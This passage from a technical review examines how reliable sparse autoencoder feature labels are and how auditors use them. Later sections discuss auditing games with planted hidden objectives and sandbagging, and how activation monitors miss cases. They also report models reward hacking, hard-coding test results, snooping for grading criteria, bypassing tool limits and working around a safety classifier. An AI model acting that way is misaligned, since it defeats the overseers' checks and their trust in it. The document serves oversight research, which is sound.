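These results seem to conflict with those of Paulo and colleagues, whose features from a random autoencoder scored only 0.54 on detection. But in Korznikov and colleagues' baselines, the rest of the autoencoder could adapt to the random part. When the decoder is fixed, the encoder can still learn when each feature should fire, and label scores are based on that firing. A good score for that version therefore doesn't show that random firing patterns are easy to label.

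In the version with limited movement, a feature can stay near its random starting direction and still align with a real concept far better than chance. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. A turn that large can raise a direction's cosine with a concept from 0 to 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

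The version with a fixed encoder is the strictest test of whether the learned firing patterns matter. Korznikov and colleagues report that it also remained competitive with the trained autoencoder. This may be partly because, as Bolukbasi and colleagues argued for BERT, the trained language model already places similar texts close together, so even a random direction picks out passages with something in common.

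Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. This test involved no labels, but it shows why a good reconstruction can't make up for an ambiguous label score, since both can look good when the autoencoder has missed most of the true directions.

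### What to report beside a score

A label score is much easier to interpret alongside baselines and details of how it was measured. Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can get on the same passages without using the label. Van der Ben and colleagues propose listing the source of text, the number of passages and how the researchers chose them, the number of draws, and the explainer, along with at least one measure of stability. Heap and colleagues recommend random baselines, as do Korznikov and colleagues.

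| Reported beside the score | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Score with shuffled labels | The scorer does well without information from the right label |
| Best rule that ignores the label | The passages or brackets give away the answer |
| Agreement over several draws | The score depends on which passages came up |
| Results for each source of text | The label works only in one kind of writing |
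| Score for a language model with random weights | The feature reflects the input text, not training |
| Score for a partly random autoencoder | The learned dictionary adds little to the score |

For agreement across draws, van der Ben and colleagues suggest an intraclass correlation of at least 0.50, and they suggest that the lists of best-scoring features should overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict. A test can meet both standards and still measure the wrong thing. For example, if every draw contains the same clue, the scores will agree with one another but still be too high.

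The report should also include how often the feature fires in ordinary text, because a balanced test hides false alarms for rare features. It should also include how many other features have the same label, because ordinary scores don't penalize shared labels.

Most of these checks are cheap. At the prices Paulo and colleagues assumed, a detection test costs about 0.6 cents per feature, so testing 250 features five times would cost about $7. The random baselines cost more because each one requires training a new autoencoder, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

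## Can better labelling close the gap?

Better labelling helps only where a feature has a pattern that its current label misses or misstates. It can't find a pattern in activations that have nothing in common, and although it can describe a feature's arbitrary exceptions, it can't remove them. The possible gain therefore depends on what share of failures comes from labels rather than from the features themselves.

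### How many failures come from the label?

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that helps researchers find out why labels fail. For each feature, the program shows three labels written by different models, beside 20 passages from across the feature's range of activation strengths. The researcher first looks for pairs of features that divide a concept arbitrarily. In one pair, the first feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated the second. Each feature had an accurate label, and the problem appeared only when an expert read the two together. The researcher then decides whether the remaining labels fit their passages and, if not, what went wrong.

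Three experts used the program on a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. They classed 45% to 51% of the features as well explained, 43% to 46% as having no coherent pattern, and only 5% to 9% as having a pattern that the label missed.

These percentages are rough. Each expert made final judgments by hand on about 100 features, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with reference judgments on 233 features, which one member of the team made with the help of a language model. The experts' own judgments averaged an F1 score of 0.60 to 0.65 across the five categories, but the classifier's averaged only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set overrepresents difficult features, so the classifier may do better on the whole dictionary. DECODE also has no category for polysemantic features or for features best described by their effect on the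 output, so some of these may be in the group without a pattern.

Two smaller checks relied on human judgment alone. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inspected 200 random features from a 262,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 3 27B. The forum study *Automating interpretability with agents* (Parkhamchuk and Payne) inspected the first 50 features of a 16,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B.

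| Check | Adequate label | Inadequate label, but a pattern exists | No coherent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | 62% | 38% | – |
| Kim and colleagues | 45–51% | 5–9% | 43–46% |
| Meng and colleagues | 11.5% | 11% | 77.5% |

The three checks used different models, dictionaries and standards. Parkhamchuk and Payne also failed labels for being hard to read or for leaving out an effect on the output, and they did not count incoherent features separately. Meng and colleagues looked only at top-activating examples, where patterns are usually clearest, so weak activations can't explain their 77.5%. Their dictionary is 16 times larger than the other two, which may explain part of that figure.

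Two checks counted both inadequate labels and features without a pattern, and found at least five times as many features without a pattern. If that is typical, a perfect explainer would raise the share of well-explained features by 5 to 11 percentage points, and any further gain would have to come from better dictionaries.

Automated scores separate the two groups poorly. Kim and colleagues tried replacing the experts with a rule based on label scores and similarity between features. The rule identified only 10% of the features without a pattern and classed 58% of them as well explained. The experts' sessions identified 67% to 87% of these features.

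### Separating kinds of failure

A single score can't tell a researcher what to change. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give each label four:

- **Clarity**: whether passages that a language model writes to fit the label activate the feature more strongly than ordinary text does.
- **Responsiveness**: whether real passages that fit the label activate the feature more strongly than real passages that don't.
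- **Purity**: whether the passages with the strongest activations fit the label. This is label recall, averaged over a range of activation thresholds.
- **Faithfulness**: whether changing the feature's strength can make the model write more about the concept.

To calculate purity, suppose four passages are ranked from highest to lowest activation, and only the first and third fit the label. A threshold just below the first passage's activation gives a label recall of 1, and one just below the third's gives 2/3. The purity is the average of the two, or 0.83.

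Different labelling mistakes lower different scores. One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but is labelled "belt". A model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high, probably because the word "belt" appears mostly in that expression in the sampled real passages. This is the "stop" problem again, and only the test with newly written text exposes it. Another feature's label correctly names its main concept, but the feature also fires on other concepts, which lowers purity. A third label is too broad, and both responsiveness and purity are low.

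Improving one score can worsen another. Puri and colleagues examined published labels for Llama 3.1 8B neurons, which came from an explainer trained to do well on simulation. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average in clarity and responsiveness, and worse in purity. Puri and colleagues' own labels for the same neurons had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. These gains partly reflect tuning, because they had used FADE, the test that produced these scores, to improve their explainer's instructions.

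### Revising a label against near misses

The most direct way to fix a label that is too broad is to show the explainer passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* looks for non-activating sentences that resemble activating ones, writes each label as separate components instead of one loose phrase, and refines it through a branching series of revisions. It finds that both the structured format and the revisions improve labels, and that testing against similar sentences exposes biases in earlier methods.

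The "stop" feature shows how a label might be revised. Suppose a text contains "stop" 20 times. The feature fires on the ten that follow "don't" or "won't", six of them after "don't". It does not fire on the three that follow other negative words, as in "never stop", or on the seven ordinary uses, such as "bus stop".

| Label | Uses covered | Uses covered that activate the feature | Label recall | Label precision |
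|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 20 | 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "Stop" after a negative word | 13 | 10 | 1 | 0.77 |
| "Stop" right after "don't" or "won't" | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| "Stop" right after "don't" | 6 | 6 | 0.60 | 1 |

The explainer starts with the label in the first row. "Bus stop" contradicts that label, so the explainer adds the negative word. "Never stop" contradicts the second label, which leads to the third. The last row shows what happens if the explainer narrows the label too far, and why each revision also needs testing on passages that do activate the feature.

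A detection test with random silent text would barely register these revisions, even though the label's precision had doubled.

Revision works well here because the exceptions follow a simple rule. An absorbed feature's exceptions may not follow one, so each revision could make its label more accurate but also longer, and the label could soon become too long to use.

In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) take the same approach to features that supposedly represent reasoning. They argue that a sparse autoencoder tends to keep stable cues that accompany a behavior and lose the variation within it. A feature that fires more on reasoning than on other text may thus be responding to a cue, such as the word "therefore". They test for this by inserting tokens into text and having a language model search for counterexamples. If "therefore"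 activates the feature in a shopping list, "reasoning" is the wrong label, even if the label fit ordinary passages well.

### Agents that run their own experiments

An AI agent can look for such counterexamples itself. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave a language model tools to find text that activates a feature more weakly, write and test sentences, steer the model being studied, and score its own labels. When sentences about music videos did not activate one feature, the agent concluded that the feature responds to recorded evidence rather than to "video" in general. For another feature, delphi's label was about the preposition "on", while the agent correctly identified words about television.

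These successes didn't raise the average score. The table compares labels for 27 features.

| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The study's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% and 84% for the automated methods, but the 58% is for detection alone and the other two figures are averages. On the same measure, the experts trailed by 14 to 16 points, not 24 to 26.

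The agent also cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. Paulo and colleagues estimated that ordinary labels cost $200 per million, or 0.02 cents each, so the agent cost about 2,000 times as much, even at the low end.

Two results give some support to Parkhamchuk and Payne's view that the features themselves limit the scores. The agent's and delphi's scores correlated at 0.81, so their low scores mostly fell on the same features. The best available label also did worse when a feature's activation was spread over many tokens. Its score averaged 92% for features that got at least half of their total activation from one token, and 77% for those that got less than a tenth from any single token. Each group had only five features.

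The other explanation is that the test doesn't reward better labels, and the experts' results fit it more closely. They wrote their labels to cover weak firings, exceptions and effects on the output, and the scorer often misapplied these labels. For one feature, delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' label also included "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. The experts correctly labelled another feature as predicting words about applications. That label scored 55%, while delphi's description of the activating text scored 85.5%.

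Balanced accuracy gives only a weak incentive to write complete labels. Suppose 95% of a feature's firings are on "so far" and 5% are on the other two phrases. A label that covers all three raises recall from 0.95 to 1, which adds at most 0.025 to balanced accuracy. If the longer label leads the scorer to make mistakes on 3% of all passages, it gets a lower score despite being more accurate.

The agent learned to tailor its labels to the test. It reworded one feature's label 45 times in a row, seeking a 2% improvement, without investigating the feature further. It rarely used steering, because knowing a feature's effect on the output didn't improve its score. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label did better than both the agent and delphi. The scores could therefore still rise somewhat, although picking the best of several noisy scores raises the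 result even when the labels are equally good.

Features with widely spread activation score lower, which could be because they have no good short label or because they need the kind of qualified label that the scorer handles badly. A fairer comparison would test two labels on passages where they disagree. For example, if "to date" activates the feature, the experts' label has better recall, regardless of its detection score.

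### Describing a feature from its direction

Every label so far depends on finding text that activates the feature. A language model can also describe a feature directly from its decoder direction. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues tested an early version of this in *Self-explaining SAE features* (2024). They asked Gemma 2B "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" and replaced the model's activation vector at X with the feature's direction. The answers depended heavily on the strength of the inserted direction. They contradicted one another when it was too weak and became generic when it was too strong.

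A larger model judged that about half of the new descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's labels. Kharlapenko and colleagues then read 100 of the disagreements. By a lenient standard, the new description alone was right in 33 cases and the old label alone in 9. By a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. The old labels were fairly weak, since GPT-3.5 had written them from a few examples.

The standard mattered because the model tended to describe a word's meaning without naming the word. One feature fires most strongly on "compile", and the model generated a definition of compiling. Another fires on words that begin with "Char", and the model generated what seem to be definitions of "charity" and "charming". A reader could not tell from these definitions that the feature responds to a spelling.

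Meng and colleagues train the model for the task. They add the feature's direction to the activation vectors h at the end of a fixed prompt:

h′ = h + αn̄v̂

Here v̂ is the direction scaled to length one, n̄ is the average length of the vectors it is added to, and α is usually 0.2. The model then completes the sentence "The target concept is:". Training adjusts the layers above this point until the model produces the feature's Neuronpedia label. The trained model can describe new features without being given any text that activates them.

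Neuronpedia's labels would make poor training material unfiltered, since Meng and colleagues had found only 11.5% of their sample usable. The researchers therefore used another language model to filter the labelled features. A feature stays only if its strongest examples clearly share one local meaning, its label specifically describes that meaning, and at least seven of eight examples fit the label. The filter is meant to remove both polysemantic and incoherent features from the training and test data.

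Meng and colleagues used 12,000 training labels for the layer 31 dictionary, the one they had checked by hand. They used 24,000 wherever enough features had passed the filter, so fewer than 24,000 must have remained at layer 31 after they set aside 2,200 for testing. That implies that under 10% of the 262,000 features passed. At layer 16, they had at least 48,000 labels for training, so at least 19% of features passed.

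The best version, at layer 16, matched Neuronpedia's label for 52% of the test features that had passed the filter and 56% of those that had passed a stricter one. Without training, the model matched the label for less than 2% of either group. At layer 31, the match rate was about 40% for both groups. If under 10% of that layer's dictionary passes the filter, the method has reproduced an apparently good label for at most about 4% of its features. Its accuracy on the rest is unknown because they have no trustworthy label to compare with.

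Agreement is also a lenient measure, because the judge accepts a description that is broader or narrower than the existing label, or strongly associated with it. It would count "animal" as agreeing with "pet", even though the broader label has lower precision. Nobody used the new descriptions to predict when the features fire, so the results don't show whether label recall or precision improved.

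Some individual descriptions do look better. Neuronpedia's label for one feature is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model's label is "forever", the word on which the feature fires most strongly in every example. But Meng and colleagues selected such cases as illustrations, and the longer label might still cover more of the cases where the feature fires weakly.

The method could be most useful for features that never fire in the researchers' sample, since it needs only a feature's direction. But the tests don't include these features, because a filter removes any feature without activating examples.

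### Descriptions without fixed labels

The methods above all give a feature one description (or several, in PRISM's case) and reuse it wherever the feature fires. Researchers can instead describe each activation vector as it occurs, without a dictionary of labeled features. Activation oracles are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, one model, the activation verbalizer, writes a description of an activation vector, and a second model reconstructs the vector from that description alone.

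Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this design reconstructs the vector from words, so anything the words fail to convey adds to the reconstruction error.

Anthropic says that verbalizers can still invent details. Suppose a model is reading about a train from Lyon to Paris, and the verbalizer describes a train from Marseille to Paris. The wrong city might move the reconstructed vector only slightly further from the original, so training would do little to discourage the mistake.

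The gap therefore takes a different form with verbalizers. A researcher can test a label on thousands of passages to see when its feature fires. A verbalizer's description applies to a single vector, so the researcher has to determine which of its details are true. They can check "Marseille" against the text the model was reading, but they can't do this for something that isn't in the text, such as the model suspecting that it is being tested, which is the kind of information that makes these methods attractive.

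One informal experiment, posted on a forum in 2026, tried to turn verbalizer descriptions into ordinary feature labels. It used 40 random features from a dictionary of 262,000 for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B. For each feature, the verbalizer described the activation vector at the peak of each of the five strongest examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarized the descriptions as a label. Both these labels and the ones Claude wrote in the usual way from the same five examples scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing.

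The dictionary itself may explain both results. Meng and colleagues checked features by hand in a dictionary of the same size, from another layer of the same model, and found no pattern in 77.5% of them. If those features score 0.50 and the rest score 0.90, the average is only 0.59, whichever labelling method is used. One feature in the experiment fires most strongly on advice about selling through the website Redbubble, but its next ten examples include a software release note and an article about an Indian bandit. Comparing labelling methods on features like this mostly adds noise. A better comparison would first select features whose firings have something in common, using a test that needs no label, such as intruder detection.

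## What does the gap mean for an audit that reads labelled features?

An audit of a language model looks for behavior that its developers didn't intend or don't know about. Auditors can search a dictionary for features with a relevant label, such as "deception". They can start by reading the transcripts on which a particular feature fires strongly. They can also use the labels of the features active during an episode to explain what the model was doing and why.

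A search for features by name misses any whose label is missing, vague or worded unexpectedly. Using a feature to flag text produces false alarms if the feature also fires on text outside its label (low label recall), and misses cases if it doesn't fire on some text the label covers (low label precision). An explanation of the model's behaviour can be wrong even when recall and precision are both high, because a label only names a topic, while the explanation has to include how the model treated that topic.

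### Finding a hidden objective

Auditing games test whether investigators can find a problem that someone has planted. In one such game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scores its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Teams who didn't know about this objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

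That result doesn't isolate what the autoencoder contributed. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) points out that audits of this kind combine it with behavioral tests and data analysis. But *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason that tools that read activations tend to help in these games. Narrow training to implant a quirk often leaves related concepts active even when nothing in the conversation mentions them, so an auditor can run the model on bland prompts and look for concepts that seem out of place.

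This strategy can work even when labels are poor. Suppose a feature labelled "scoring rules" fires on something else half the time. The label would still look odd in a conversation about poetry, and the auditor could follow it up by questioning the model. If that led nowhere, the auditor would have wasted a few questions.

Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

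The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. Adding a sparse autoencoder helped little on any type of model. The best tools used another model to write many varied prompts and collect the responses, without reading activations. They raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

The autoencoder clearly helped in one case, though the average doesn't show it. Some of the models were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of them, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose labels about regulation and criticism of government gave the agent ideas for questions. Other tools did better on the same model, with up to 15 successes.

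In another case, the agent received a relevant label but didn't follow it up. The model it was investigating had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder tool returned a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Either a better label or a better investigator might have helped.

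The benchmark tests only one way of using labels. The tool returned features from 50 fixed prompts, so the agent couldn't search the dictionary or see which features fired on its own questions. The autoencoder and its labels came from the original Llama model, and the extra training may have changed what some features respond to.

Even a relevant label can be hard to interpret. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies models that deliberately underperform on tests. The investigators didn't use sparse autoencoders because training them would have taken too long. A later analysis of one of the models found that a feature labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was much more active on evaluations than in ordinary chat. The difference was especially clear compared with the original Llama model and with a version that a password had restored to full performance.

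The investigators might have read this as evidence of sandbagging, but the label would fit equally well with an honest model that was unsure of its answers. The comparison with the unlocked version makes sandbagging more plausible, but an auditor of a real model would have no unlocked version to compare. The researchers remained divided on whether autoencoders would have helped.

### Reusing labels on a new model

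Every new model normally needs its own autoencoder and its own labels. Wu and Che propose a reference feature atlas, which lets auditors reuse labels from models they have already studied. They train one dictionary jointly on several reference models. Its encoder reads all their activation vectors for a piece of text and produces one list of feature activations, z. Each reference model has its own decoder. To add a new model with activation vector h, Wu and Che keep z fixed and fit only a new decoder D:

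h ≈ Dz

The features keep their labels because z doesn't change. But z comes from the reference models, so a feature that is active on a text shows how those models represent the text, not necessarily how the new model represents it. Wu and Che therefore don't count an active feature as evidence by itself. The feature must also have a substantial direction in the new model's decoder, match the behavior under investigation, or change that behavior when researchers intervene on it. They treat the labels as hypotheses and check them with new examples, altered prompts and causal tests.

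Wu and Che built atlases from sets of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then added a fifth model that hadn't been used to build the atlas. The atlas left 59% of the variance unexplained for Mistral and 73% for Qwen 2.5. The reused labels therefore cover less than half of the variation in either model's activations.

To cover the rest, Wu and Che train a second dictionary on the residual, h − Dz. Its features are the most interesting for an audit because they represent what the reference models don't account for, but they start with no labels. Wu and Che tested this dictionary by giving Mistral and Qwen hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand or the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The planted objective was the top-ranked feature in all six runs, while an ordinary autoencoder and a dictionary shared by two models both failed to recover it on Mistral. Objectives this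 strange are easy to recognize. A slight bias that the reference models share would be much harder to find, because the atlas might reconstruct it as normal.

### Monitoring transcripts during training

Anthropic used labelled features on a much larger scale to monitor Claude Mythos Preview during training. The company describes the procedure in the model's system card, the document that reports its safety tests:

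1. **Choose features.** An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs for a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. Researchers used the pairs to find matching features, and added others that had stood out in individual transcripts.
2. **Flag transcripts.** They took a sample of training transcripts at intervals and recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set, a reference collection of transcripts.
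3. **Remove clusters.** A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts. It removed groups in which the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
4. **Review the rest.** The researchers filtered the remaining groups for notable or concerning behavior and read the most concerning ones themselves.

Contrastive pairs reduce an audit's reliance on labels. A pair might be two accounts of a programming task, one where the programmer fakes a test result and one where they fix the bug. A feature that fires only on the first is a candidate deception feature, whatever its label. This protects against choosing a feature because of a misleading label, but the feature may be responding to some other difference between the accounts, such as how often they mention tests.

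A small number of pairs can also mislead by chance. Suppose 10,000 irrelevant features are active on both texts in each of ten pairs, and each feature is equally likely to be higher on either text. About ten of them (10,000 ÷ 2¹⁰) will be higher on the "deception" text in all ten pairs. With 20 pairs, probably none would be.

More pairs wouldn't fix the misses caused by absorption, because a general feature for deception could separate most pairs correctly and still fail to activate on some kinds of deception in real transcripts. The pipeline also can't flag a concept that nobody put on the list, or one that is present only in the reconstruction error.

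The high threshold in the second step removes the weak firings, which fit labels worst. But the threshold is relative to the calibration transcripts. If 5% of them contained deception and produced the highest activations, a threshold at the top 1% would catch only a fifth of those.

Taking the maximum also makes longer transcripts more likely to be flagged. Suppose unrelated text has the same small chance of crossing the threshold at every token, and a 1,000-token transcript has a 1% chance of being flagged. A 10,000-token transcript then has an almost 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Comparing transcripts only with others of similar length would remove this effect.

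The third step deals with the most obvious false alarms, since a feature for deception should fire when the model reads a novel about a con artist. But removing a whole group also removes any real case the pipeline put there by mistake. For example, a transcript in which the model reads about a security flaw and then exploits it could end up in the group about security flaws.

Human review catches many of the remaining false alarms, but the reviewers never see the transcripts that no feature flagged. Anthropic gives examples of what the pipeline found but doesn't estimate how much it missed. Researchers would have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts or plant known cases to estimate that.

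A feature's meaning may also change during monitoring. Anthropic trained the autoencoder on one snapshot of the model and found that the effects of individual features on behavior often changed as the model's training continued. A label that described a feature's effect well at one point might therefore need rechecking later.

### What a flag and a silence are worth

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over many features. Suppose an auditor monitors 100 independent features, each of which flags 1% of ordinary transcripts. The chance that none of them flags a given transcript is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of ordinary transcripts get at least one flag, and about 26% get two or more.

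If 100 features each flag 1% of ordinary transcripts, those transcripts get an average of one flag each. Features for related concepts tend to fire together, so the share of transcripts flagged would probably be lower than if the features were independent, but the total number of flags wouldn't change. Even with independent features, keeping the overall share at 1% would require each one to flag only 0.01% of ordinary transcripts, and that stricter threshold would miss more real cases.

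Suppose 10 out of 10,000 transcripts contain the behavior, and a single feature fires above the threshold on 60% of those and on 1% of ordinary transcripts. The 60% figure is a kind of label precision, close to what Huang and colleagues measured for GPT-2 neurons.

| | Transcripts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior present | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Behavior absent | 9,990 | 100 | 9,890 |
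| All | 10,000 | 106 | 9,894 |

Only about one flagged transcript in 18 (5.7%) contains the behavior, but someone reading transcripts at random would find it in only one in 1,000 (0.1%). When the feature doesn't fire, the probability falls only to 0.04%, and the unflagged transcripts still contain four of the ten cases.

Getting no flag from a feature is only weak evidence that the behavior is absent, which is easier to see when the auditor already has reason to suspect the behavior. If its probability is 50% beforehand, a flag raises that to 98%, but no flag lowers it only to 29%.

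In one Anthropic case study, an early version of Mythos Preview was instructed not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While working on another problem, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that this was an accident. The circumstances also suggest an accident, and they may be better evidence. The lack of active features adds little evidence unless those features are known to activate on deliberate searches of this kind.

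Using several features helps only if they miss different cases. Three independent features that each miss 40% of cases would together miss 6.4%, but features that all depend on the same cue will fail to activate on the same transcripts. The same problem arises when a behavior is repeated. Suppose a feature catches 60% of cases on average and a behavior occurs 20 times. If the feature misses cases at random, it will almost certainly catch the behavior at least once, but if it always misses that kind of case, it will miss all 20.

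### "Guilt and shame" and "policy violation"

The monitoring pipeline flagged an episode in which the model had to delete files as part of a code change. Because of a bug in the training task, it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. As it considered this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. Anthropic judged the solution valid but worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore an implied restriction even when it represented doing so as morally wrong, and that this lesson could spread to other situations.

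The label was a good reason to read the transcript, which revealed the missing tool. That finding holds whatever the feature represents, but the worry about moral wrongdoing depends on what it represents. The feature might also respond to apologies, awkward workarounds or admissions that something went wrong, in which case emptying a file could activate it without the model making any moral judgement. Researchers could test this by giving the model similar workarounds that break no restriction. If the feature activated just as strongly, "guilt and shame" would be the wrong description of this episode.

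The "policy violation" feature fired in a session where the model tried to put a dangerous permissions setting into a script. A safety classifier blocked the attempt, and the model acknowledged that the block was right. It then planned to replace the setting with a placeholder and a comment telling the user to add the setting at launch. The classifier blocked this as well, and the model wrote a clean script.

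The feature fired during the first attempt and the acknowledgement. The acknowledgement was about breaking a rule, so the feature could have been responding to the topic. The workaround is more informative because, as the model wrote it, a second policy-violation feature fired along with features for evasion and secrecy, although the text mentioned none of these things. The labels therefore added information that a keyword search would have missed.

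A reader who saw only those labels might conclude that the model knew it was doing wrong and tried to hide it. But Anthropic also had descriptions from an activation verbalizer, which suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate because the task required the setting and the user would make the decision. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the circumvention of a check, and that they did not show the model thought this was wrong.

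That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is limited too. Verbalizers can invent details. The descriptions also came from the first block, while the secrecy features fired later, as the model wrote the workaround, and the model's attitude could have changed in between. The word "violation" in the label combines a fact about the action with a judgement of it, and the activations don't show whether the model shared that judgement.

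### From labels to causes

To explain an episode, an auditor has to choose among a very large number of active features. Claude 3 Sonnet averaged up to 300 per token, and at that rate a 1,000-token transcript could contain as many as 300,000 activations. An auditor who quotes a dozen labels may have picked the important ones, or only those that fit a story. When an early Mythos Preview searched a program's memory for login credentials, features for risky code, persistence after failure and discovering a reward were all active. Anthropic speculated that the drive to finish the user's task had outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. The labels fit this explanation, but they would also fit others.

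Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such labels help explain behavior. Their pipeline, CHIVE, finds unexpected behavior in a model, then edits the prompt to see what changes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the familiar names had apparently caused it.

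A predictor model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged whether a proposed edit would change the behavior. It always saw the transcript. In some tests it could also make up to five requests, each for the labels of the 15 most active features at up to 32 tokens. The labels made no measurable difference. On Gemma, AUROC changed by between −0.005 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and every confidence interval included zero. An activation oracle and a natural language autoencoder didn't help either.

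Poor labels may explain part of this result. Karvonen and colleagues used Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 3 27B, and Meng and colleagues had found few adequate labels in the dictionary they checked for that model. But better labels might not have been enough. The tools usually described both the part of the prompt in question and the behavior, which the predictor could already see in the transcript. They almost never described one as the cause of the other, and a list of feature labels can't express such a connection at all. For the natural language autoencoder, an explicit statement of cause appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

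In a blog post about the same experiments, Karvonen and colleagues apply the result to Anthropic's system cards. Three of the four authors work at Anthropic. They point out that "the model viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have attempted the bypass otherwise. That condition is a causal claim, and they recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive evidence only. They also note that system cards deal with more sophisticated behavior than the experiments did, and often make claims about what a model believed rather than why it acted. The tools might do better in those cases, but nobody has the correct answers to check them against.

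Anthropic continued to make claims of this kind in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which again has a section on automated monitoring of internal activations. The section's headings include unverbalized awareness of misaligned behavior, unverbalized negative reactions, and internal motivations for stopping tasks early. In the summary, Anthropic concludes that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. A label about transgression is a reason to investigate that claim, but to establish awareness, an audit would have to show that the model recognizes an act as forbidden and isn't merely processing text about one.

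### Are labels good enough for finding leads?

Defenders of these methods can accept all of these limits, because they argue that labels are for generating hypotheses, which auditors then test in other ways. The earlier calculation supports them. Even if a feature missed 40% of cases and was wrong in 17 of every 18 flags, reviewers reading what it flagged would find a real case about 57 times as often as by reading at random.

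In one of Anthropic's examples, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, features for snooping and bypassing security fired while the model got around the limits of its browser tools to run shell commands. The transcripts show that the model did both, even if the labels are poor.

Different claims need different support:

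| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| This transcript is worth checking | A strong activation and a roughly accurate label |
| The model broke a restriction | The transcript itself |
| The model represented its action as a violation | A label that also holds on similar text without a violation |
| The model thought the action was wrong | Tests that separate recognizing a violation from disapproving of it |
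| The model acted for this reason | An experiment that changes the supposed reason |
| Nothing of this kind is present | A measured miss rate on known cases of the same kind |

The first two claims are justified despite the gap between features and labels, but the last is justified only if the auditor has measured how often the feature fails to activate when the behavior is present. For example, if an auditor planted 100 varied cases of the behavior and the feature activated on all of them, the auditor could be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3%, but only for cases like the planted ones.

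Screening the labels first should give an auditor fewer false leads. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses sparse features to audit predictions about clinical trials, tested whether the features had verifiable concept names. For predictions of whether a trial would be completed, 46% of the features passed a standard test and 25% passed a harder one, compared with 20% and 4% for random directions. But keeping only the features that passed the harder test would remove three-quarters of the dictionary, so a search that found nothing would be even weaker evidence of absence.

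Karvonen and colleagues object that good hypotheses may not be hard to find. They took four case studies in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behavior, such as a reply in Russian to an English prompt. They described each behavior to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 without mentioning the cause. For every behavior, each model's first three guesses included the reported cause in at least 60% of attempts, and usually in all of them. If these cases are typical, auditors mainly need help deciding which hypothesis is right, the task for which labels are least useful.

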